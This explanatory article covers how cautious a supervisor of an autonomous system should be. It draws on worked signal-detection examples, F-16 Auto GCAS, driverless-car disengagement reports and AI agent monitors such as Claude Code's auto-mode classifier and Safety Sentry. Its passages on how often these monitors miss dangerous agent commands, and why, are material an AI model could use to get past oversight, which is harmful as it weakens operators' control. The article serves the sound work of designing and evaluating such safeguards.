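# Reliability against intervention rate in supervised autonomy: setting how cautious a supervisor should be

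## What a supervisor does and why caution costs interventions

In supervised autonomy, one system carries out a task on its own while a second mechanism watches it and can interrupt. The acting system is usually a robot, a vehicle or an AI agent. The supervisor is the monitor, gate or rule that determines, at each check, whether the acting system continues. If the acting system does not continue, the fallback takes over or decides what happens next. The fallback can be a person, a stronger model, a simple safe controller, or just a stop. An intervention occurs whenever the supervisor blocks the acting system's own next action, replaces it, or holds it for a decision.

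Reliability and intervention rate describe how well a supervised system works. Reliability is the share of tasks that end well with the supervisor and fallback in place, where "well" can mean successfully or only without harm. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per step, task, hour or mile. Operators want high reliability and few interventions. They usually adjust how cautious the supervisor is, and a more cautious supervisor prevents more failures but also intervenes more often.

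### Three supervised systems

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used a language model to plan a robot's actions. At each step, the model proposes several next actions with a confidence for each, and a statistical rule discards those with too little confidence. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which one if there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. When a real robot arm sorted toy food items, it succeeded in 38% of trials without help and 74% with help, and it asked for help at 58% of planning steps. That rate was high partly because the experimenters deliberately withheld some of the person's preferences from the robot. In simulation, stricter error targets raised both the success rate and the amount of help.

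Claude Code is a programming agent that runs commands on its user's computer. It originally asked for the user's approval before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, a classifier (itself a language model) that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands and allows or blocks the next one. Reading files and editing inside the project folder skip this check. After a block, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to proceed, and the user is asked to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in this mode since August 14, 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

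The roles are reversed in the F-16 fighter, where a human pilot is the acting system and software is both supervisor and fallback. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a training flight over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The software continually projects the path the aircraft would follow if it began that fixed manoeuvre, compares the path with a terrain map, and takes control when the path is about to meet the terrain. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and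 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

### Why the trade-off exists

A supervisor has to decide whether to intervene before anyone knows how the task will end. Most supervisors condense the available evidence into an alarm score, which is higher when failure looks more likely, and intervene when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes a supervisor more cautious. In Auto GCAS, the evidence is the time left before a recovery becomes impossible, and the score rises as that time runs out.

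Some tasks headed for success score higher than some headed for failure, so any threshold low enough to catch every failure will also interrupt some tasks that would have succeeded. The scores overlap because the same evidence can precede either outcome. A robot that has barely moved for twelve seconds may be stuck or working out a new route. A command that overwrites the history of a shared code repository is correct if the user wanted it and destructive if not. Anthropic examined dangerous commands that its classifier had let through and found that, in most cases, the classifier had identified the danger but had taken something the user said earlier as consent.

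When scores overlap, any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention in a task that would have succeeded without it. A miss is a failure in which the supervisor did not intervene. Lowering the threshold prevents some misses but causes more false alarms.

Anthropic's test results show both errors at two levels of caution. A fast filter instructed to err towards blocking stopped 8.5% of ordinary commands and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full check, which adds a slower review of whatever the filter flags, stopped only 0.4% of ordinary commands but let through 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates are much less certain because they come from only 52 dangerous commands, while the figures for ordinary commands come from 10,000 real ones.

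False alarms waste time and can also lead people to abandon the supervisor. Before Auto GCAS, the F-16 had six different warning systems. Air Force Magazine reported that they often sounded too early, that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. (Warnings also could not help an unconscious pilot.) The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Test pilots who deliberately flew at the ground did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, and the system waits until between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. Hobbs and colleagues note that one pilot told researchers a single false pull-up would probably be enough for pilots to turn the system off. For low flying, pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety margins, which gives them less protection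 but fewer unwanted recoveries.

Suppressing false alarms can also be dangerous, because it can block necessary interventions. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. The car's software detected her six seconds before impact and determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary. Uber said that, to reduce erratic behaviour, it had not enabled emergency braking in self-driving mode. It had also not designed the system to alert the driver.

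The right level of caution depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the way is unacceptable and reopening needlessly does almost no harm.

### Origins

The idea has three older sources. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the study of supervisory control, in which a computer controls a process from moment to moment while human operators intermittently give it instructions and receive information from it. Sheridan's supervisor was a person, but in many current systems software supervises and a person is the fallback. Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, where an operator had to judge whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft or noise. It measures how well an observer can tell the two apart separately from how readily the observer reports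 a target, and the terms "false alarm" and "miss" come from it. C. K. Chow introduced the reject option in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. It lets a machine reject a character instead of naming it when the identification is too uncertain, and Chow's rule sets the threshold according to how serious an error is compared with a rejection.

### A worked example

Signal detection theory also provides a simple model for quantifying the trade-off. In this example, 100 of 1,000 tasks would fail without a supervisor, so the base rate is 10%. Each task has one alarm score. (A real supervisor may check a task hundreds of times; the single score can stand for the highest value it reaches.) The scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for tasks that would succeed and 2 for tasks that would fail.

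With the threshold at 1, halfway between the means, the average failing task lies one standard deviation above the threshold, so about 84% of failing tasks trigger an intervention. The average succeeding task lies one standard deviation below it, so about 16% of succeeding tasks also trigger one.

| | Supervisor intervenes | Supervisor does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Task would have failed (100) | 84 caught | 16 missed |
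| Task would have succeeded (900) | 143 false alarms | 757 left alone |

The intervention rate is 227 per 1,000 tasks, and 143 of those interventions, or 63%, are false alarms. The supervisor handles 84% of each group correctly, but false alarms outnumber catches because of the base rate, with nine times as many tasks succeeding as failing. With the same scores and threshold but only 10 failing tasks in 1,000, the supervisor would catch 8 of them and raise 157 false alarms. A better acting system therefore makes each intervention less likely to be necessary, unless someone changes the threshold.

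### Ranking tasks and stating probabilities

An alarm score can be good or bad in two separate ways. The first is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks tasks that will fail above tasks that will succeed. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen failing task has a higher score than a randomly chosen succeeding one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the worked example, it is 0.92.

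Calibration is agreement between the failure rate that a score or threshold implies and the actual rate. If a supervisor gives a group of tasks a 30% chance of failure, about 30% of them should fail. The raw scores in the example are not probabilities, but they are easy to convert. At a score of *s*, the odds of failure are the base-rate odds of 100 to 900 multiplied by the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves, which is e^(2*s*−2). At a score of 1, the curves are equally high, so the chance of failure is the base rate, 10%. At a score of 2, it is 45%.

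A supervisor can be well calibrated and still useless for choosing where to intervene. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether a robot would complete a simulated manipulation task. One method predicted the average success rate for every attempt. On one robot model, it had the lowest calibration error, 0.017, but an AUROC of exactly 0.500, because identical predictions cannot rank the attempts. The paper's own method had a larger calibration error, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876.

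### What happens after the supervisor intervenes

An intervention may fail to save a failing task, and a false alarm may spoil a task that would have succeeded. The rescue rate, *r*, is the share of interrupted failing tasks that the intervention saves. The harm rate, *h*, is the share of interrupted succeeding tasks that it spoils. In the worked example, suppose *r* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.02. The fallback then saves 76 of the 84 failing tasks caught, and false alarms spoil about 3 of the 143 succeeding tasks they interrupt. Reliability, here the share of tasks completed successfully, rises from 90% to 97.3%. Of the 27 failures, 16 are misses, 8 are tasks that the fallback could not save, and 3 are tasks that false alarms spoiled.

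Published figures often use a different denominator. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compares the same tasks run with and without a supervisor. It reports a "recovery rate" over all tasks that fail without the supervisor and a "disruption rate" over all tasks that succeed without it, whether or not the supervisor interrupts them. By these measures, the worked example has a recovery rate of 76% and a disruption rate of 0.3%. Both rates depend on how good the fallback is and on when the supervisor calls on it, so they change with the threshold even if *r* and *h* stay fixed.

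The same accounting applies when the fallback is not a person. Huang and colleagues briefly handed control of a simulated robot to a stronger policy. When they did this in the 10% of attempts that their score ranked as riskiest, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Handoffs to the same policy in a random 9% of attempts raised success only to 89.7%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right attempts. They chose the attempts after seeing each one's full course, though not its outcome, and a live supervisor could not see that far ahead. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually leads to one retry by the agent. Depending on the fallback, an intervention rate of 227 per 1,000 tasks may therefore take hours of an operator's day or add only a small computing bill.

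When a person does answer, needless requests take time from their other work. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise an exploring robot while also checking images of objects it had found. Fixed rules, such as one triggered when the robot stopped moving, sent an average of 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session, and 47% of them led to an intervention followed by measurable progress. A learned policy that considered whether help was likely to be useful sent an average of 10.7 alerts, and 63% did. The robot also explored more ground with the learned policy, 678 square metres compared with 596 under the fixed rules. If only the threshold changes, greater reliability requires more interventions, but a better supervisor can improve both.

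## Measuring both sides and drawing the curve

An evaluator can draw the trade-off as a curve, with the intervention rate on the horizontal axis and reliability on the vertical one. Each threshold gives one point. The frontier is the best reliability attainable at each intervention rate with a given supervisor and fallback, and the operating point is the point on it where a deployed system runs. To plot a point, the evaluator must decide which events are interventions, what to divide them by, and which outcomes are successes. Researchers make these choices differently and often use the same name for different quantities.

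### What to count as an intervention

Interventions take several forms, and a single total hides how much they differ in how disruptive they are. A request pauses the acting system until someone answers a question or approves an action. In a takeover, a person or another controller does part of the work. A block stops one action but leaves the acting system free to try another. A refusal rules out an action whatever the user wants. A stop ends the task or holds the system in a safe state.

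*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), which covers language models that act in business software, defines the "human intervention rate" as the share of trials in which, after the initial request, a person had to approve an action, choose between ambiguous matches or correct a mistake by hand. It reports automatic blocks separately. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, defines interventions as rejections by an automatic verifier and errors from the software environment, such as one for a badly formed command. An agent that triggers hundreds of automatic blocks and never needs a person would have an intervention rate of zero by the first definition and a very high rate by the second.

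Some metrics also have names that imply a judgement their formulas do not contain. *CORA* (2026), which studies agents that operate mobile phone apps, defines its "over-intervention rate" as the share of steps at which the supervisor calls in a diagnostic component, whether or not the step needed it. It defines its "goal achievement rate" as the share of steps that the agent carries out, whether or not the agent reaches the goal. A supervisor that never intervened would therefore have a perfect score on both.

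### Rates per task, per step and per minute

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives one formula for the share of tasks with an intervention and another for interventions per step. The two measures can differ widely. If one task in ten triggers twenty blocks and the other nine trigger none, 10% of tasks have an intervention, but the average is two per task.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a review of safety in robotic manipulation, define the intervention rate as a share of time:

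ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ 1[mₜ = 1]

N is the number of tasks and T the number of time steps in a task. The term 1[mₜ = 1] equals 1 if an intervention is active at step t and 0 if not. The inner sum, divided by T, gives the share of one task's steps under intervention, and the outer sum averages that share over all tasks. A robot that waits for help during 30 of 100 steps has an intervention rate of 0.3, whether it waits once for 30 steps or 30 times for one step each.

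Because the formula averages over tasks, a short task counts as much as a long one. Suppose interventions cover 5 steps of a 10-step task and 5 steps of a 100-step task. The average of the two shares is 27.5%, but interventions cover 9% of all the steps. *I3L* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from human corrections, uses per-task averages to follow progress between training rounds and pools all the steps to compare operators. It also reports the number of takeovers, how long they lasted and how many tasks needed none.

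Measuring intervention as a share of time can overstate how often a person acts. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) reports that drivers were overriding the standard version of a driver-assistance function for 54.68% of the driving time, and a version that learned from their corrections for 22.97%. A change to the set speed counts as an override for as long as it stays active, so one button press can add several minutes.

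An operator's workload is the number of interventions multiplied by the time each one takes. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a guard for AI research assistants that called on a person 45 to 94 times in a benchmark of 828 examples, depending on the model. Reviewers took about 53 seconds to assess a reference and 57 seconds to assess a report, for a total of 40 to 90 minutes per run. They disagreed with the guard in only one or two cases per run, so they spent nearly all of that time confirming its decisions.

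### How small rates add up

A false-alarm rate that looks negligible per step can still affect many tasks. Suppose a supervisor falsely interrupts 0.4% of harmless steps, the rate at which the full check in Claude Code stopped ordinary commands. If steps are independent, the chance that 100 of them all pass is 0.996^100, or 67%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. That chance is 8% for a task of 20 steps and 87% for one of 500. To keep it at 5% over 100 steps, the supervisor could interrupt only about one harmless step in 2,000.

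Steps within a task are rarely independent. An unusual project folder may cause repeated false alarms in one task while other tasks have none. With a rate of 0.4% at each of 100 steps, the average is always 0.4 false alarms per task, but the share of tasks affected can be anywhere from 0.4%, if the alarms all fall on the same tasks, to 40%, if no task has more than one. The 33% figure is therefore only a first estimate, and it is better to count the affected tasks directly.

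Some methods define the error over the whole task. *E-valuator* (2025) predicts, while an AI agent is still working, whether the agent's final output will be wrong. Its false-alarm rate is the share of runs that would end in a correct output but in which the alarm sounds at any step. This rate is more useful than a per-step rate to someone who has to answer the alarms, because its meaning does not change when tasks get longer.

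### What to count as success

In the worked example, 973 of the 1,000 tasks succeed when the threshold is 1. The supervisor leaves 757 of these alone and intervenes in the other 216. The acting system would succeed at 900 tasks with no supervisor, so none of these counts measures its own ability. Lowering the threshold to 0 reduces successes without help to 450, although the acting system has not changed.

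Success after an intervention is also easy to misread. *The Verifier Tax* defines a "recovery rate" as the chance of success given at least one intervention. In the example, it is 95% (216 of 227). It would still be 62% with a fallback that saved none of the failing tasks, because most interventions are false alarms and nearly all of those tasks succeed anyway. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with people, avoids this problem with a "rescue rate", which divides only by the tasks that fail without help. The recovery rate in *The Intervention Paradox* uses the same denominator. *HAS-Bench* reports human steps as a share of all steps separately, as a measure of human effort, since more human involvement does not necessarily improve the result.

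Researchers disagree about whether a safe stop is a success. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system that notices a gap in its own reasoning and then abstains or passes the matter to a person has behaved reliably and should get credit. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts only harmless tasks the agent completed without leaving a draft for review. A draft may be the correct outcome, but the user still doesn't have the finished work.

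The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a supervisor helps. Suppose that every intervention in the worked example were a harmless stop, with nobody to finish the task, and that every miss did harm. With the threshold at 1, 757 tasks would be completed and 984 would be free of harm. With the threshold at 0, 450 would be completed and 998 would be free of harm. Without a supervisor, both figures would be 900, so either setting greatly reduces harm but also leaves fewer tasks completed. Reporting both figures lets readers see how many completed tasks are given up for the added safety.

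A task can also be completed in a harmful way. Kim and colleagues note that a robot can finish a task after unstable grasps, excessive force or near misses. *The Verifier Tax* divides successes into safe ones and "unsafe" ones, in which the agent reached the goal by breaking a rule. A supervisor that blocks rule-breaking may lower the overall success rate while raising the rate of safe success.

### Why disengagement reports compare poorly

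The best-known public intervention counts come from driverless cars. From 2014, California required companies testing them on public roads to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. *New CA DMV Numbers ...*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, compares three companies using the reports for December 2024 to November 2025.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
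|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox and Waymo were not measuring the same thing, so the table cannot be used to rank their cars by reliability. Zoox's figure is three times Waymo's, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If disengagements were independent events, a 95% interval would run from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles for Zoox and from 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo.

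The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes companies' disengagement reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Companies differ in their vehicles, routes, environments and testing strategies, as Lin, Guo and colleagues note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026). A company that tests on the hardest streets will have more disengagements than one that tests on easy roads. The reports also leave out simulation, private roads, other states and all driving under deployment permits, the stage after testing, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). A company that has moved its most dependable operations to a deployment permit therefore reports only the testing that remains.

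Disengagement rates would still be hard to compare even if the cars and roads were identical. Suppose one company tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt and another tells them to wait. The first company will have more disengagements and probably fewer crashes. The two companies are at different points on the same frontier, and a disengagement rate gives only the horizontal position. Telling whether a high rate reflects a poor car or a careful driver also requires measuring the failures that remained.

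Comparing one company with itself over time removes some of these problems, but the counts need careful statistical treatment. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, allowing for the miles driven each month. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. The usual margin of error assumes that disengagements occur independently, but Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that this assumption implies. After widening the margin accordingly, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI were still statistically significant after the same correction.

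California dropped the requirement in 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV said that companies had to report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and that the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies must now report takeovers only when a malfunction or degradation kept the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the DMV's summary of the new rules, also lists immobilised vehicles, hard braking, wider collision reporting and miles travelled. These measures are closer to failures, but companies must still judge which takeovers followed a malfunction.

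### Sweeping the threshold

To draw a curve from test data, an evaluator needs an alarm score for each task and a record of how the task ended without intervention. The evaluator sorts the tasks from the highest score to the lowest and moves the threshold down the list. Each task the threshold passes adds one intervention. If the task would have failed, expected successes rise by the rescue rate *r*, and if it would have succeeded, they fall by the harm rate *h*. When a supervisor intervenes, the evaluator can't see how the task would have ended otherwise, so the data should come from runs in which the supervisor only observes, or from replaying alternatives from the same state.

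In the worked example, the bell curves replace the list, and *r* stays at 0.9 and *h* at 0.02 as the threshold moves.

| Threshold | Failing tasks caught | False alarms | Interventions per 1,000 tasks | Successes per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 945 |
| 1 | 84 | 143 | 227 | 973 |
| 0 | 98 | 450 | 548 | 979 |
| Always intervene | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 972 |

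The curve climbs steeply at first because the tasks with the highest scores are mostly failing ones. The first 70 interventions bring 45 extra successes, or one for about every 1.6 interventions. If the operator had picked tasks at random, 227 interventions would have raised successes only to 916.

The number of interventions needed for each extra success rises quickly after that. Before rounding, moving the threshold from 2 to 1 adds 156.4 interventions and 28.3 successes, or about 5.5 interventions per extra success. Moving it from 1 to 0 adds 320.8 interventions and 6.1 successes, or about 53 per extra success. The average over the whole range is about 7 interventions per extra success, which doesn't show this increase.

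Those figures for interventions per extra success are averages over wide steps. The figure at one exact threshold depends on the tasks whose scores lie right at it. If a share *p* of them would fail, one more intervention adds *pr* − (1 − *p*)*h* successes on average. At a score of 2, where 45% of tasks would fail, each intervention adds 0.39 successes, so an extra success takes 2.5 interventions. At a score of 1, where 10% would fail, it takes 14.

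The same expression explains why the curve eventually bends down. An intervention stops helping when *pr* equals (1 − *p*)*h*, which here means one failing task for every 45 that would succeed. Tasks that score about 0.2 have this mix. With the threshold set there, the supervisor intervenes 477 times and 979.2 tasks succeed, the most that this supervisor and fallback can achieve. At a threshold of 0, successes fall to 978.9. Below that, nearly every new intervention is a false alarm, and the fallback spoils more tasks than it saves, though both numbers are small. If the supervisor always intervenes, the fallback rescues 90 failing tasks and spoils 18 good ones, leaving 972 successes.

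If interventions did no harm, the curve would keep rising to 990, though more and more slowly. A 2% harm rate is enough to make it turn down, so an evaluator who assumes interventions are harmless will overestimate the reliability of the most cautious settings.

### Safety Sentry

The worked example has smooth curves and known outcomes. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, swept a threshold on test data. Safety Sentry is a small language model that reviews each action an AI agent proposes in workplace software, such as a ticketing system or a password manager. It lets the agent execute an action whose scope is clear, such as adding a label to a ticket. It asks the user when the action may be acceptable but something is missing or ambiguous, such as a payment with no amount or a file name that matches two files. It refuses actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, such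 as exporting access tokens.

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 7,767 labelled steps and tested it on another 1,436. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and audited the whole test set. The over-ask rate is the share of steps labelled "execute" at which the model asks, and the under-ask rate is the share of steps labelled "ask" at which it executes. These correspond to false alarms and misses, except that the labels record what the supervisor should have done, not how the task would have ended.

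The model assigns a probability to each decision. If "refuse" has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise, it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". It executes if this score reaches the threshold and otherwise asks. The score measures confidence that the action can go ahead, so a higher threshold makes Safety Sentry more cautious, the opposite of its effect in the worked example. Raising the threshold increases over-asking, reduces under-asking and leaves refusals unchanged.

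The sum of the two error rates was lowest at a threshold of 0.68, where over-asking was 5.05% and under-asking was 4.96%. Chen and colleagues call this the balanced point. Each rate comes from roughly 500 steps, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 7%. The reviewers agreed with the labels 92% of the time, so some of the remaining errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. If a task has ten steps in a row that should all go ahead and the errors are independent, an over-ask rate of 5.05% gives a 40% chance of at least one needless question.

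Most of the other models that Chen and colleagues tested made one kind of error much more often than the other.

| Model | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (the same model before training) | 22.99% | 47.04% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.70% | 57.79% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 81.11% | 15.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.52% | 14.75% |

DeepSeek-V3 asked few needless questions because it rarely asked at all, while Qwen3.5-0.8B asked too often. Claude Opus 4.7 was balanced, but both of its error rates were nearly three times Safety Sentry's. For every model they compared, Chen and colleagues found a threshold at which Safety Sentry had lower rates of both errors. However, Safety Sentry had an advantage because it had learned from thousands of examples with the same kind of labels, while the others had only a written prompt. Part of the gap therefore comes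 from familiarity with the labelling rules. The other models were also measured at only one setting each, because providers of closed models do not reveal the probabilities needed to vary the threshold.

Chen and colleagues repeated the sweep for three services. The balanced threshold was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system, which they interpreted to mean that riskier services need more caution. But the sum of the two rates weights both errors equally on every service, so the consequences of a mistake cannot have produced the difference. The thresholds differ because the model's probabilities relate differently to the labels on each service. They are also imprecise, because the test set has only 688 steps from eight services, an average of 86 each. Still, the differences show that one threshold can give different error rates on different kinds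 of work.

Results on an email service that the model had never seen support the same conclusion. At the threshold of 0.68, over-asking rose to 16.49% and under-asking to 7.69%. The test had 198 steps, and the percentages match 16 over-asking errors in 97 steps and 3 under-asking errors in 39. With so few steps, the 95% intervals are wide, about 10% to 25% for over-asking and 3% to 20% for under-asking. Over-asking fairly clearly increased, but there is too little data to tell whether under-asking changed.

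The sweep measures only the supervisor's errors. Chen and colleagues did not record what users answered or whether their answers saved the task, so the curve cannot show how many extra successes a question produces.

### Comparing supervisors fairly

Chen and colleagues found the threshold of 0.68 by searching the test set itself, which tends to make the result look better than it is. When many thresholds are compared, the one with the lowest measured error owes part of its score to luck, which does not carry over to new tasks. To check for this, they trained again with some of the data held back, chose a threshold on the held-back part, and tested it once. The new threshold was 0.65, with 4.63% over-asking and 5.12% under-asking, so the original result was only slightly too optimistic. The risk is greater with fewer failures or more settings to choose from. When a task has many steps, all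 of them should go into the same part of the data, because otherwise the test will contain near copies of steps that influenced the choice.

Both coordinates of a point need an interval. The interval for misses is usually wider, because its width depends on the number of failures in the test, not the total number of tasks. In the worked example, a supervisor that catches 84 of 100 failing tasks has a catch rate between about 76% and 90%. For one that catches 8 of 10, the interval is 49% to 94%, and another thousand successful tasks would not narrow it. If steps from the same task tend to fail together, the evaluator should treat the whole task as one observation, or the interval will be too narrow.

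A comparison of two supervisors should also use the same tasks, fallback and intervention rate for both. Suppose a weaker supervisor's scores for failing and succeeding tasks are only one standard deviation apart, instead of two as in the worked example. With its threshold at 0, it intervenes 534 times per 1,000 tasks, and 967 tasks succeed. With the stronger supervisor's threshold at 2, only 945 succeed. A test at these settings would favour the weaker supervisor, but only because it intervened more than seven times as often. When both intervene 227 times, 973 tasks succeed with the stronger supervisor and 946 with the weaker one.

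## Choosing the threshold from costs, budgets and limits

The frontier shows the reliability attainable at each intervention rate, but an operator still has to choose a point on it. If the operator can compare the cost of an intervention with the cost of a failure, they can calculate which point to choose. If the fallback can handle only a limited number of interventions, the operator can set a budget and catch as many failures as possible within it. If one kind of error is unacceptable, the operator can limit its rate and accept the resulting rate of the other.

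All three approaches lead to the same kind of supervisor. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) studied classifiers that may decline to answer, under three goals: minimising total cost, answering as many cases as possible within an error limit, and making as few errors as possible while answering a required share of cases. They proved that, for each goal, the best strategy is to decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds a threshold. The approaches differ in what the operator has to know and in what happens to the threshold when conditions change.

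### Calculating the threshold from costs

Let *V* be how much more a success is worth than a failure, *c* the cost of an intervention in the same units, and *p* the probability that the task will fail. If a failure counts as zero, letting the acting system continue has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*V*. If the supervisor intervenes, the fallback saves a share *r* of failing tasks and spoils a share *h* of succeeding ones, so the expected value is

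[*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)]*V* − *c*

Intervening is better when this exceeds (1 − *p*)*V*, which simplifies to

*prV* − (1 − *p*)*hV* > *c*

The left side is the expected gain from rescuing failing tasks minus the expected loss from spoiling good ones. Solving for *p* gives the rule: intervene when

*p* > (*c*/*V* + *h*)/(*r* + *h*)

Only the ratio *c*/*V* matters, so the operator needs to know how many interventions a success is worth but does not need a price for either. The cost *c* should include the operator's time and the delay to the task, but not the damage interventions do to good tasks, which is already included in *h*.

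In the worked example, *r* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.02. If an intervention costs a twentieth of the value of a success, *c*/*V* is 0.05 and the supervisor should intervene when the failure probability exceeds 0.07/0.92, or 7.6%. The odds of failure at a score of *s* are e^(2*s*−2)/9, so the failure probability reaches 7.6% at a score of 0.85.

| *c*/*V* | Failure probability at the threshold | Threshold | Interventions per 1,000 tasks | Successes per 1,000 tasks |
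|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 0.40 | 403 | 979 |
| 0.05 | 7.6% | 0.85 | 265 | 975 |
| 0.2 | 23.9% | 1.52 | 126 | 960 |

A twentyfold increase in the cost of an intervention cuts the number of interventions by about two thirds. If interventions cost nothing, the rule gives a threshold of about 0.2, where the example's curve stops rising.

### Chow's rule

Chow, who introduced the reject option, gave the best-known version of this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads characters should reject a character when the expected loss from naming it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If a rejection always prevents the error and never causes one, *r* is 1 and *h* is 0, and the rule above becomes *p* > *c*/*V*.

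*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two possible answers, where an error has a cost of 1 and a rejection has a cost of 0.2. The classifier should answer only when one of the two has a probability above 0.8. The decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, a supervisor most needs accurate probabilities near its threshold.

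Applying Chow's rule to an imperfect fallback makes a supervisor too cautious. With *c*/*V* at 0.05 in the worked example, the rule gives a threshold of 0.63 instead of 0.85. The supervisor then intervenes about 65 more times per 1,000 tasks and gains 2.4 successes, but those interventions cost as much as 3.3 successes are worth. With *c*/*V* at 0.01, the rule has the supervisor intervene once the failure probability reaches 1%. Below 2.2%, interventions spoil more tasks than they save, so those made between 1% and 2.2% would lower reliability as well as cost money.

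### Failures that cannot be undone

Lasting harm makes a failure worse and so increases *V*. Suppose an intervention costs $5 of a reviewer's time and a success is worth $100 more than a harmless failure, so *c*/*V* is 0.05. If a failure would also destroy records worth $10,000, *V* rises to $10,100 and *c*/*V* falls to about 0.0005. Under the rule, the supervisor then intervenes at a failure probability of 2.2% instead of 7.6%. Increasing *V* further would barely lower this threshold, because *h* keeps it from falling much below 2.2%.

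That result depends on an assumption that is often wrong. With a single *V*, the rule treats a good task that the fallback spoils as being as bad as a failure by the acting system. A reviewer who wrongly refuses a deletion leaves the task unfinished but does not destroy the records. The operator should then use separate amounts, *D* for what a rescue gains and *S* for what a spoiled task loses:

*p* > (*c* + *hS*)/(*rD* + *hS*)

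With *D* at $10,100 and *S* at $100, the supervisor should intervene when the failure probability exceeds 0.08%, or about one in 1,300. In the worked example, it would interrupt 938 of 1,000 tasks. An operator might as well require approval for every such action, especially since checking a probability that small would take many thousands of tasks.

The same agent may also read files, where a mistake does little harm. At a failure probability of 1%, the figures above justify letting it read a file but stopping it before it deletes the records. A supervisor that knows what each action could destroy can therefore set a different threshold for each type of action. It has to intervene before the deletion, because no fallback can rescue the task afterwards.

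### When people disagree about costs

Franc and colleagues note that the cost of a rejection can be hard to define when it is in different units from the cost of an error. A hospital, for example, may be unable to agree on how many minutes of a nurse's time one avoided medication error is worth. It can then help to start with a proposed threshold and work out the costs it implies. Rearranging the rule gives an implied *c*/*V* of *pr* − (1 − *p*)*h*, which is the number of successes that one more intervention adds at that threshold. In the worked example, an extra success takes 2.5 interventions at a threshold of 2 and 14 at a threshold of 1, so choosing either threshold implies that a success is worth that many interventions. A manager who believes that a failure is as bad as 50 unnecessary interruptions cannot consistently defend either threshold. At a threshold of 0, the implied ratio is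 negative, so no positive cost justifies that setting.
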